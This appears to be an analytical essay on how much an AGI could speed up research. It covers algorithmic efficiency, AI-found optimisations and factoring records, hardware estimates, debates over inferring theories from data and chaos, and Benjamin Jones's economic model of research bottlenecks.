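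Some of the progress comes from better data, including data that one model produces to train another. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the language model BERT's ability with 3 per cent as much training compute. Distillation helps companies catch up with a leader, but the first AGI would have no better model to imitate. It could still train smaller copies of itself that cost less to run. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall in running costs.

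The most important dispute is about scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Other published results added less than another factor of 10.

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grew as the models did. They extended this trend to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023 and accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up 88 per cent of that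 gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Algorithmic efficiency can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything, because an algorithm's advantage over older ones can grow with scale. Byrnes imagines that the Transformer is *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A researcher who compared models over those seven years would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if all of it came from making the same Transformer bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had stayed the same. An AGI confined to existing hardware would have no additional compute, so past rates of improvement may exaggerate what it could achieve.

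The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and their conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also notes that AI abilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that progress does not depend on scale, because its data were too sparse to test this.

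### Gains that AI systems have found

AI systems already do some of this work. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a matrix multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that routine must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time. The system made another routine, FlashAttention, up to 32.5 per cent faster.

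Google's engineers had already worked hard on these systems, so the small percentages are not surprising. For the matrix routine, AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated tests. Code like this also helps immediately because it makes an existing model cheaper to train or run, whereas a new model design brings no benefit until someone has trained a model with it. Beam's main training run took about three weeks.

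AI systems were still unreliable at writing fast chip-level code in early 2025. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) found that the best models matched the speed of PyTorch, a standard software package, in fewer than 20 per cent of tasks. By September 2026, AI agents could adapt an entire number-factoring program to run on GPUs. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number into primes, and researchers measure progress by factoring public challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

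PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition used its Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. By the usual running-time formula for the number field sieve, the standard factoring method, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. The records show how much an AI system can do with idle hardware and old software, without a better algorithm. Weis warned that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys.

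The speed of these records partly reflects how little effort people had put into the problem. Few had a reason to spend months on a GPU version of factoring software, whereas thousands of engineers work on making language models more efficient.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested AI research systems on language models directly. The systems started from a working program that trains a small model and tried to improve it on nine targets, one at a time. For each target, a system could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes on a single GPU, and the resulting model had to meet a minimum accuracy. The table gives the best result from any system for each of six targets.

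| Target | Starting program | Best result | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens needed | 399 million | 152 million | 2.6-fold |
| Training time | 600 seconds | 210 seconds | 2.9-fold |
| Model size | 50.3 million parameters | 13.2 million | 3.8-fold |
| Training FLOPs per token | 239 million | 52 million | 4.6-fold |
| Time to generate text | 465 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 9.4-fold |
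| Peak training memory | 44 GiB | 0.37 GiB | 118-fold |

These gains are large for less than a day of training per target. But they came from separate searches, so we can't multiply them together, and the required accuracy was slightly lower than the starting program's. The starting program came from a project that rewarded accuracy within a fixed training time, which probably explains why the systems reduced memory use much more than training time.

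Chen and colleagues also retrained six of the winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. After 30 minutes, the best of those designed to save training time was as accurate as the original was after about 46 minutes. That is a speed-up of about 1.5, compared with the 2.5 that the system that wrote the program had reached in the short tests. By the end of the hour, the original had overtaken all six. The winning programs adjusted how fast their models learned to suit a ten-minute run, so some of their advantage was specific to runs of that length.

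Other discoveries remained useful for longer. A new search that could reuse ideas from all nine targets produced a model the same size as the original that was more accurate after a full hour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the ideas would help a model thousands of times larger.

### How little hardware might be enough

Better algorithms could matter a great deal if AGI needs as little hardware as Byrnes thinks. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC would be enough. He reasons from the brain, estimating that signals cross its synapses 10^13 to 10^14 times a second and that imitating each crossing takes about one FLOP. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the graphics card he has in mind, can do about 8 × 10^13 FLOPs per second. Byrnes thinks this is more than enough, because a good program would reproduce what neurons achieve without simulating each one.

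Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes kept his headline estimate, but he says he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, most likely because researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more compute.

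Other guesses vary widely. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per second five years after its first demonstration, about 3,600 times what the card can do. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests that a Cray-1 supercomputer from the 1970s is probably too weak for a dangerous AGI, and that IBM's Watson from 2011, which was 500,000 times faster, is probably powerful enough.

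This difference in efficiency matters most for how many copies of an AGI could run. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips could run about 330 copies of an AGI that needed 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per second. If a better program needed only 10^14, the same chips could run about a million. An inefficient first AGI would therefore be scarce and expensive, which would limit what it could do at first. But better software could then greatly increase the number of copies without any new chips.

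*The Price of Progress* found a threefold yearly improvement in running costs. At that rate, closing the gap would take about seven years. At tenfold a year, it would take three and a half. An AGI working on its own efficiency might be much faster than the people who achieved those rates, but only insofar as it could find improvements without waiting for training runs to test them.

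## How much can be worked out without new experiments

An AGI that could predict the result of a training run, or of any other scientific experiment, wouldn't have to wait for it. How much waiting it could avoid depends partly on how much it could infer from existing data.

### A message from the stars

The best-known argument that a great deal can be worked out without new experiments comes from a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People treat the changes as bits. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits.

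The bits form a grid, and the world's scientists have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. Two theories survive: that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. To check that they aren't just fitting theories to noise, they show new students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second grid are strong evidence against the automaton. The third grid reveals accelerations and requires a major revision, but the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

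The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim aliens who are simulating our universe. People trick them into providing internet access and build nanomachines in the aliens' world. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, so the people think about 60 billion times faster.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

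Yudkowsky's story can't be evidence of what a real superintelligence would infer, because he chose what the grids contained. But it makes the good point that people tend to assume the limit on what data can reveal is close to what they could work out themselves, when it may be far higher. The story also assumes that the data contain the answer and that somebody has the resources to find it. Even then, its heroes rely on experiments, since they read the aliens' physics papers and get alien laboratories to make their molecules.

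### Kelly's objection

Four months later, Kevin Kelly published a reply to this way of thinking, *Thinkism* (2008), though he was answering a different scenario. In that scenario, a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism".

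His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a smarter scientist can't make a cell's metabolism run faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

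"Nothing new" is too strong. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, though physicists needed a collider to confirm in 2012 that the prediction was right. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he argues against instant discovery. The mathematics of evidence gives some support to that narrower claim.

### How much evidence a theory needs

Yudkowsky himself says that a single bit of evidence can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Picking out the right one of *N* equally likely hypotheses therefore takes, on average, at least log₂*N* bits of relevant evidence, or about 20 bits for a million hypotheses.

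Twenty yes-or-no tests could identify the right hypothesis among about a million if each test split the remaining hypotheses evenly. A test with a 90 per cent chance of one result yields only 0.47 bits, so a search using such tests would take at least 43 on average. If each test takes a month, running 20 in sequence takes 20 months, but numbering the hypotheses in binary would allow all 20 tests, one for each digit, to run at once and finish in a month. Real experiments rarely divide theories so neatly, and however fast someone thinks, they would still have to wait a month for the results.

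The number of bits is rarely the obstacle in fundamental physics. Suppose a program stating a physical theory fits into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. Distinguishing it from every other program of that length would take at most about 8,000 perfectly informative bits. The first grid in Yudkowsky's story has 500 times as many bits.

Finding the program is much harder. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, testing one program per operation for a year, could get through only the programs of up to about 192 bits, or 24 characters of text. Solomonoff's method avoids this only by ignoring how much computation the search takes. A real superintelligence would have to be good at guessing where to look. Yudkowsky does have a reason for optimism, since Riemann had worked out the geometry of general relativity before Einstein needed it.

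### When two theories fit the same data

Bits also have to be relevant. For two theories A and B, the rule for updating on evidence is

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however much more thinking a scientist does. The scientist may still prefer the simpler theory, but that preference belongs in the odds assigned before seeing the data.

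*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023) explains that the main problem with the falling apple is that different theories fit the same observations. Apples that accelerate downwards at the same rate are consistent with Newton's law of gravity, but also with ground that pulls on everything equally, or with a camera on an accelerating spaceship. Preferring the simplest explanation would even count against Newton's theory, because it requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as the apple.

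Having two apples in the picture wouldn't help. If each weighs 100 grams and they hang half a metre apart, Newton's law implies that their gravitational attraction would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

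titotal, a computational physicist, also played a trick on readers. The post opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could get general relativity from them. Both pictures came from computer animations whose code contained neither Einstein's theory nor Newton's.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses, which is weaker than the claim titotal refutes. This seems defensible, because the spaceship explanation is close to Einstein's starting point, that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. But an engineer needs to know which hypothesis is true, and three frames of video aren't enough to determine that.

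Old data can sometimes test a new theory. Astronomers knew before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity explained the difference. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that careful thinkers could therefore tell Einstein was right without waiting for the eclipse of 1919. titotal cites the same measurement to show how much precise observation general relativity depended on. I see no conflict between these two points.

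 Nobody needed a new experiment because astronomers had already spent centuries on the old ones.

Having the right data doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the theory that explains it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes several related attempts. One researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it Einstein's lift thought experiment, along with observations such as the photoelectric effect. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Another model, given data from simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, produced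 a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are structurally incapable of this kind of leap from a few observations to new axioms. The experiments are weak evidence for a permanent barrier. A model that one person trained on old books may reveal little about the largest systems. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planetary model, told reporters that AI had made real conceptual progress when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026.

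### What chaos hides

In some systems, even someone who knows the laws perfectly can't predict very far ahead. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. For instance, weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than historical averages.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and at least *L* = 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball is off course by a small distance *d*, it hits the curved edge at an angle that differs by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles that difference, so after the ball travels a distance *L* to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or 5*d*. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with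 every bounce.

If the largest acceptable error is 2 centimetres, then

number of predictable bounces = log(2 cm / initial error) / log 5

With an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre, about three bounces can be predicted. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds log(1,000,000)/log 5, or 8.6, bounces, for a total of about 12. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from doing much better, however intelligent they are.

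Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence may still help predict chaotic systems. Forecasters can often predict a chaotic system's statistics when they can't predict its exact path, as they do with climate, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind would also rule out human planning, even though people manage to plan in a chaotic world. The objection works against the claim that chaos makes superintelligence impossible, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos limits some abilities.

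A better reply is that an agent can often steer a system instead of predicting it. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, away from the chaotic part of the table. A double pendulum is a standard example of chaos, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. If a player could somehow correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce, the error would grow to only half a millimetre by the next disk, and the ball could keep bouncing indefinitely.

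Steering a chaotic system requires sensors and some way to act on it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that anyone who loses contact with such a system also loses control of it. An AGI would therefore need equipment in the right place, which thinking alone can't provide. Sometimes it could prepare for the possible outcomes instead, just as people build houses that withstand most weather.

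### Simulations and better experiments

Simulation can replace an experiment when people already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power for the calculation. Engineers train robots in simulation, for example. But a simulation only computes the consequences of what its makers put into it, so it can't reveal a law they left out or got wrong.

*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that someone must check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. This objection is fair for a cell, because nobody knows which details matter. Leaving things out is less of a problem for a planet's orbit, because an astronomer can ignore almost everything about the planet except its mass, position and velocity. Researchers also don't have to repeat the check for every use. Once engineers trust a model of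 airflow, they can test thousands of wings on it.

Where experiments are unavoidable, an AGI could try to learn more from each one. In an example from If Anyone Builds It, an AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make a series of drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory. Designers can also skip a test by allowing for either result. For example, according to the website, GPS satellites carried two clocks, one programmed with Einstein's theory and one without.

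AI systems can already design informative experiments in simple settings. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA describes its test of AI agents in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws. The agents had up to 24 hours to run experiments of their choice with three to six virtual instruments. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world. Neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics.

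Experiments in these worlds take almost no time, so slow equipment can't explain the failures. The agents either chose the wrong experiments or misread the results. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models have come out since, so this limit may not last, though a real ecology experiment would still take a season.

### AlphaFold

Protein folding, the problem in the scenario Kelly mocked, has become a good test of both positions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predictions. Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, counts protein folding among the hardest bottlenecks in science that AI has overcome.

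DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures by then, and DeepMind has published more than a thousand times as many predictions. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, which biologists had to sequence. Even the 2020 contest depended on laboratories, because its organisers judged the predictions against newly measured structures that the contestants hadn't seen.

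In principle, much of this data might have been unnecessary. A protein's sequence and surroundings largely determine its shape, through physics that people already understood. A large enough computer could have calculated many of the shapes without the archive, but for most proteins the calculation was too large for any existing computer. The measured structures provided a shortcut. A more intelligent system might have needed far fewer of them, though nobody knows how many.

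Yudkowsky is therefore right that existing data can contain far more information than people have extracted, and AlphaFold shows how quickly a machine can replace experiments once it has learned to extract that information. Kelly is also right that someone has to collect the data or find a practical way to calculate the answer from existing knowledge. An AGI would probably make its quickest discoveries in fields with large archives or well-understood laws. If nobody has measured what a new drug does to people over ten years, an AGI could make a better guess than a doctor, but it might have to wait ten years to be sure.

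## How much extra intelligence speeds up research: an economic model

Slow experiments are one of the things that can hold research back when intelligence is plentiful. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) borrowed a general way to think about these limits from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei suggested asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

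### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, human constraints (such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials), and the laws of physics. Only the last is absolute. Given time, an intelligent system could help build a bigger particle accelerator, replace some animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish, or find ways to make clinical trials less bureaucratic. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less over time.

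Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, given millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

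Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat and refine them. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. This makes sense if latency is the main limit, because each project needs a few rounds of experiments, which can't fit into a year.

Some readers thought Amodei underrated the ways around the limits he describes. They pointed out that he gives no reason for AI to stop improving near the level of the best humans. They also argued that a large population of AI systems could put more thought into one obstacle than our civilisation has put into any subject, and that robots might run experiments at least ten times faster than people. Amodei had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to keep getting smarter but thinks other factors will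 limit how much that helps. This answers the objection only if those factors are hard to get around, which the readers dispute.

Amodei also doesn't present his forecast as the fastest pace possible. He assumes that a well-behaved AI would obey the law and avoid disrupting society, and he says his scenario is probably close to the most change society could absorb.

### Research as a set of tasks

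Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models what would have to be true for such a guess to be right.

In the model, research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. If *r* is the amount of work done on each task, then

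rate of progress = *K* × (average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where *K* covers everything else that affects progress. The number θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and a great deal of work on one task could make up for a lack of work on another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the tasks with the least work count for most.

In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones gave an example with θ at −1, which makes the formula a harmonic average. In the example, researchers get one unit of work done on every task, then become infinitely productive at half of them. The ordinary average would be infinite, but the harmonic average only doubles because the other half of the tasks are a bottleneck.

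Economists usually describe the strength of bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In this model it equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5. If machine work then becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, researchers increase the ratio of machine work to human work by only about 0.5 per cent, so they spend a smaller share of their budget on machines.

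When θ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula takes a form that economists call Cobb–Douglas, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas. With two inputs, it is

rate of progress = *K* × (machine work)^*s* × (human work)^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of spending that goes to machines. That share stays the same however cheap machine work becomes. Both inputs are still necessary, since progress stops if either is zero, but there is no ceiling. If *s* is one third, a thousandfold increase in machine work makes progress ten times faster, and a billionfold increase makes it a thousand times faster.

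### Where the ceiling comes from

Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks to make the fastest possible progress. If θ is −1, the best plan is to spend on each task in proportion to the square root of what a unit of its work costs. The result is

rate of progress = *K* × budget / (average of √cost over all tasks)²

Machine tasks make up the same share, *s*, of this average as they do of the budget. Now suppose all the machines become λ (lambda) times as productive for the same price. The square root of their cost falls by a factor of √λ, so

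speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/√λ)²

As λ grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*)². For other negative values of θ, Jones defines *b* = θ/(θ − 1), and the two results become

speed-up = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × λ^(−*b*))^(−1/*b*)

ceiling = (1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*)

In official statistics for the United States and other rich countries, labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones takes *s* to be one third. With θ at −1, *b* is one half and the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Infinitely capable machines would therefore make research just 2.25 times as fast if they did only the tasks machines do today. Machines ten times better than today's would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

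By Amdahl's law, eliminating a third of the work makes research only 1.5 times as fast. Jones gets a further factor of 1.5 because the laboratory can move the money it used to spend on machines to the remaining tasks, which then receive 1.5 times as much. The extra money helps if the laboratory is short of technicians, but it may not help at all if the laboratory is waiting for cells to grow. In that case the true ceiling would be closer to 1.5.

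The table shows how the results depend on θ when *s* is one third.

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Machines 10 times better | Machines 1,000 times better | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 2.2 | 10 | None |

The value of θ makes little difference if machines get ten times better, but it matters if they get thousands of times better, which is the case people have in mind when they argue about superintelligence.

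In the model, the marginal return to intelligence equals *s*, the machines' share of spending. Improving machines by 1 per cent therefore speeds up research by about a third of 1 per cent at first. With θ at −1, a tenfold improvement in machines reduces their share of spending from 33 to 14 per cent, so the next 1 per cent improvement speeds up research by only 0.14 per cent.

Even these figures overstate AI's effect, because much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and equipment that intelligence can't replace. If AI became infinitely capable at only half of today's machine tasks, while equipment such as particle accelerators stayed as it is, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

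That would still matter a great deal over a long period. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, about 1.44 times as fast, would make living standards 50 times higher after 150 years, compared with about 15 times higher without the increase. But this change is far more gradual than the argument for fast progress predicts.

### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

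A superintelligence would presumably also take over work that people do now. The next table varies the share of human tasks that AI takes over and the factor by which machines as a whole improve. It uses Jones's assumptions that θ is −1, that machines account for a third of the spending, and that they already do half of the tasks.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machines no better than now | Machines 10 times better | Machines infinitely capable |
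|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No ceiling |

The tasks that people still do limit how much AI can speed up research, however capable it is. Machines ten times better than today's that took over 90 per cent of human tasks would speed up research more than infinitely capable machines that took over half of them. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 53 per cent of human tasks, no matter how capable it was. It would have to be over a hundred times better than today's machines if it took over 60 per cent, but only about 11 times better if it took over 80 per cent.

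If machines took over every research task but were no better than they are now, the gain would also be small, with research going only 2.25 times as fast. That gain depends on Jones's assumptions, which imply that machines are about four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they already do. If machines were only as cost-effective as people, giving them the remaining tasks would not speed up research.

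Machines also tend to improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that in the American economy, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. So automating a task may save little at first, but productivity at that task then grows faster. Over 30 years, an advantage of 3 per cent a year compounds to a factor of about 2.4.

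The largest figures in the table assume that every machine, including the microscopes, becomes infinitely capable, so a brilliant AI alone would not be enough to reach them. Suppose AI took over 90 per cent of the human tasks and became infinitely capable at those and at half of the existing machine tasks, while the other half stayed the same. By the same formula, the ceiling would fall from 225 to about 18. Even if AI took over all the human tasks, the ceiling would be 36.

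For Amodei's tenfold forecast to be right under these assumptions, AI would have to take over more than half of what biologists do. He expects AI to do nearly all of their work, including designing experiments and running them by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people. But when AI instructs a technician, a human is still doing the task. The number of tasks AI takes over therefore depends on robots as well as intelligence.

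The speedup also depends on reliability. Jones points out that a school test measures average performance, so a system that gets 98 per cent right does very well, but a rocket missing 2 per cent of its parts doesn't fly. If a project has 100 essential steps and a system gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, the whole project succeeds only 13 per cent of the time unless someone catches the mistakes. Checking is then another task, which people will have to do until AI can do it reliably.

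The same disagreement about breadth appears in forecasts for the whole economy. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, his term for bottlenecks. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier. Both forecasts are far above recent growth rates, so someone can believe in bottlenecks and still expect AI to change the economy substantially.

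In the economy as a whole, bottlenecks apply within each field and again between fields. If research became ten times as fast in half of all fields and stayed the same in the rest, the harmonic average speedup would be only 1.8 times. That average matters for living standards, which depend on many kinds of goods and services, but a particular technology depends only on progress in the fields behind it.

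### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Nobody has measured θ directly for AI in most fields. Benjamin Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, on how the results of scientific and inventive teams depended on who was in them. θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they studied, and about −1 in the median field. But they measured how well one team member can make up for another, and a machine may not replace a technician to the same degree.

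Jones also argues from history. Analysing data is a large part of economists' work, and statistical software can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up dramatically, although Jones admits that this is hard to measure. Over about five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of around 10^17, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled.

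These examples are good evidence that brilliance at a few tasks speeds up research only a little. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because no earlier machine took over most of the tasks in a field of research.

Researchers could estimate θ for a field by varying how much work goes into each task and measuring the effect on the results, but few have tried. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets very different elasticities depending on the model used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports "almost no evidence" on how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. Some studies measure how much AI helps people at work, but they seldom record improvements in AI in a form economists can use for this purpose.

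### Fixed budgets and prices

Jones's figures are for progress per dollar, with wages and equipment prices held constant. He considers this a reasonable starting point because research accounts for only about 3 per cent of the economy. But the assumption could make his estimates too low or too high.

If AI made research more productive, governments and companies might spend more on it. Progress in the model is proportional to the budget, so doubling the budget would raise the speed-up from 2.25-fold to 4.5-fold. But if every laboratory tried to hire more technicians at once, technicians' wages would rise, and moving money to the bottleneck would achieve less.

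Doubling all the work might also fail to double progress, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. Jones leaves this out, but Tadepalli includes it in his model of AI research by raising research output to a power below 1. The right power is uncertain. If it were one half, Jones's ceiling of 225 would fall to 15.

### Can intelligence change the list of tasks?

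Jones's model assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a cleverer researcher might find a way to skip the slowest one. In the formula, skipping a task has the same effect as giving it to an infinitely capable machine. If better planning made half of the human tasks unnecessary and machines were infinitely capable at theirs, the ceiling would rise from 2.25 to 9, even if AI hadn't learned to do any of the skipped tasks.

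Brilliance can therefore produce breadth, as in Amodei's example of replacing animal experiments with tests on cells, though the model treats them as separate quantities. Duraisamy used Amdahl's law to estimate that AI could speed up commercial aviation by a factor of only about 1.4, but says the shares might change once AI passes some threshold.

Coey (2026) makes a similar criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, but Coey argues that people would aim their research at bottlenecks because whoever removed one could make a great deal of money. He also doubts that numbers estimated from the past 40 years will still hold once AI changes how scientists find and combine ideas.

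However, new tools can also create new tasks for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers vastly improved some of the main tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work. The new tasks might include building more complicated detectors or checking more results. A large reward for removing a bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it. Drug companies have had strong incentives to shorten clinical trials for decades, but the trials are still a bottleneck.

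This is probably the most important uncertainty in the model. Jones's ceilings would be a good guide to what an AGI could achieve if it could only work through the existing list of tasks faster, but they would describe only the first few years if it could often change the list.

### When ideas get harder to find

The speed-ups described so far apply at the moment AI improves. Later progress depends on whether each advance makes the next one harder or easier. Jones represents this by multiplying the rate of progress by *Z*^φ, where *Z* is the level already reached, such as the efficiency of a solar panel or average lifespan. If φ (phi) is negative, progress slows as researchers use up the easier discoveries, and if it's positive, earlier discoveries help with later ones.

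With constant research effort, steady percentage growth requires φ to be at least 1, because each 1 per cent gain is a bigger step than the last. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both economic growth and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. When φ is below 1, growth slows unless research effort keeps increasing, so a one-off improvement in AI would raise the growth rate more at first than in the long run.

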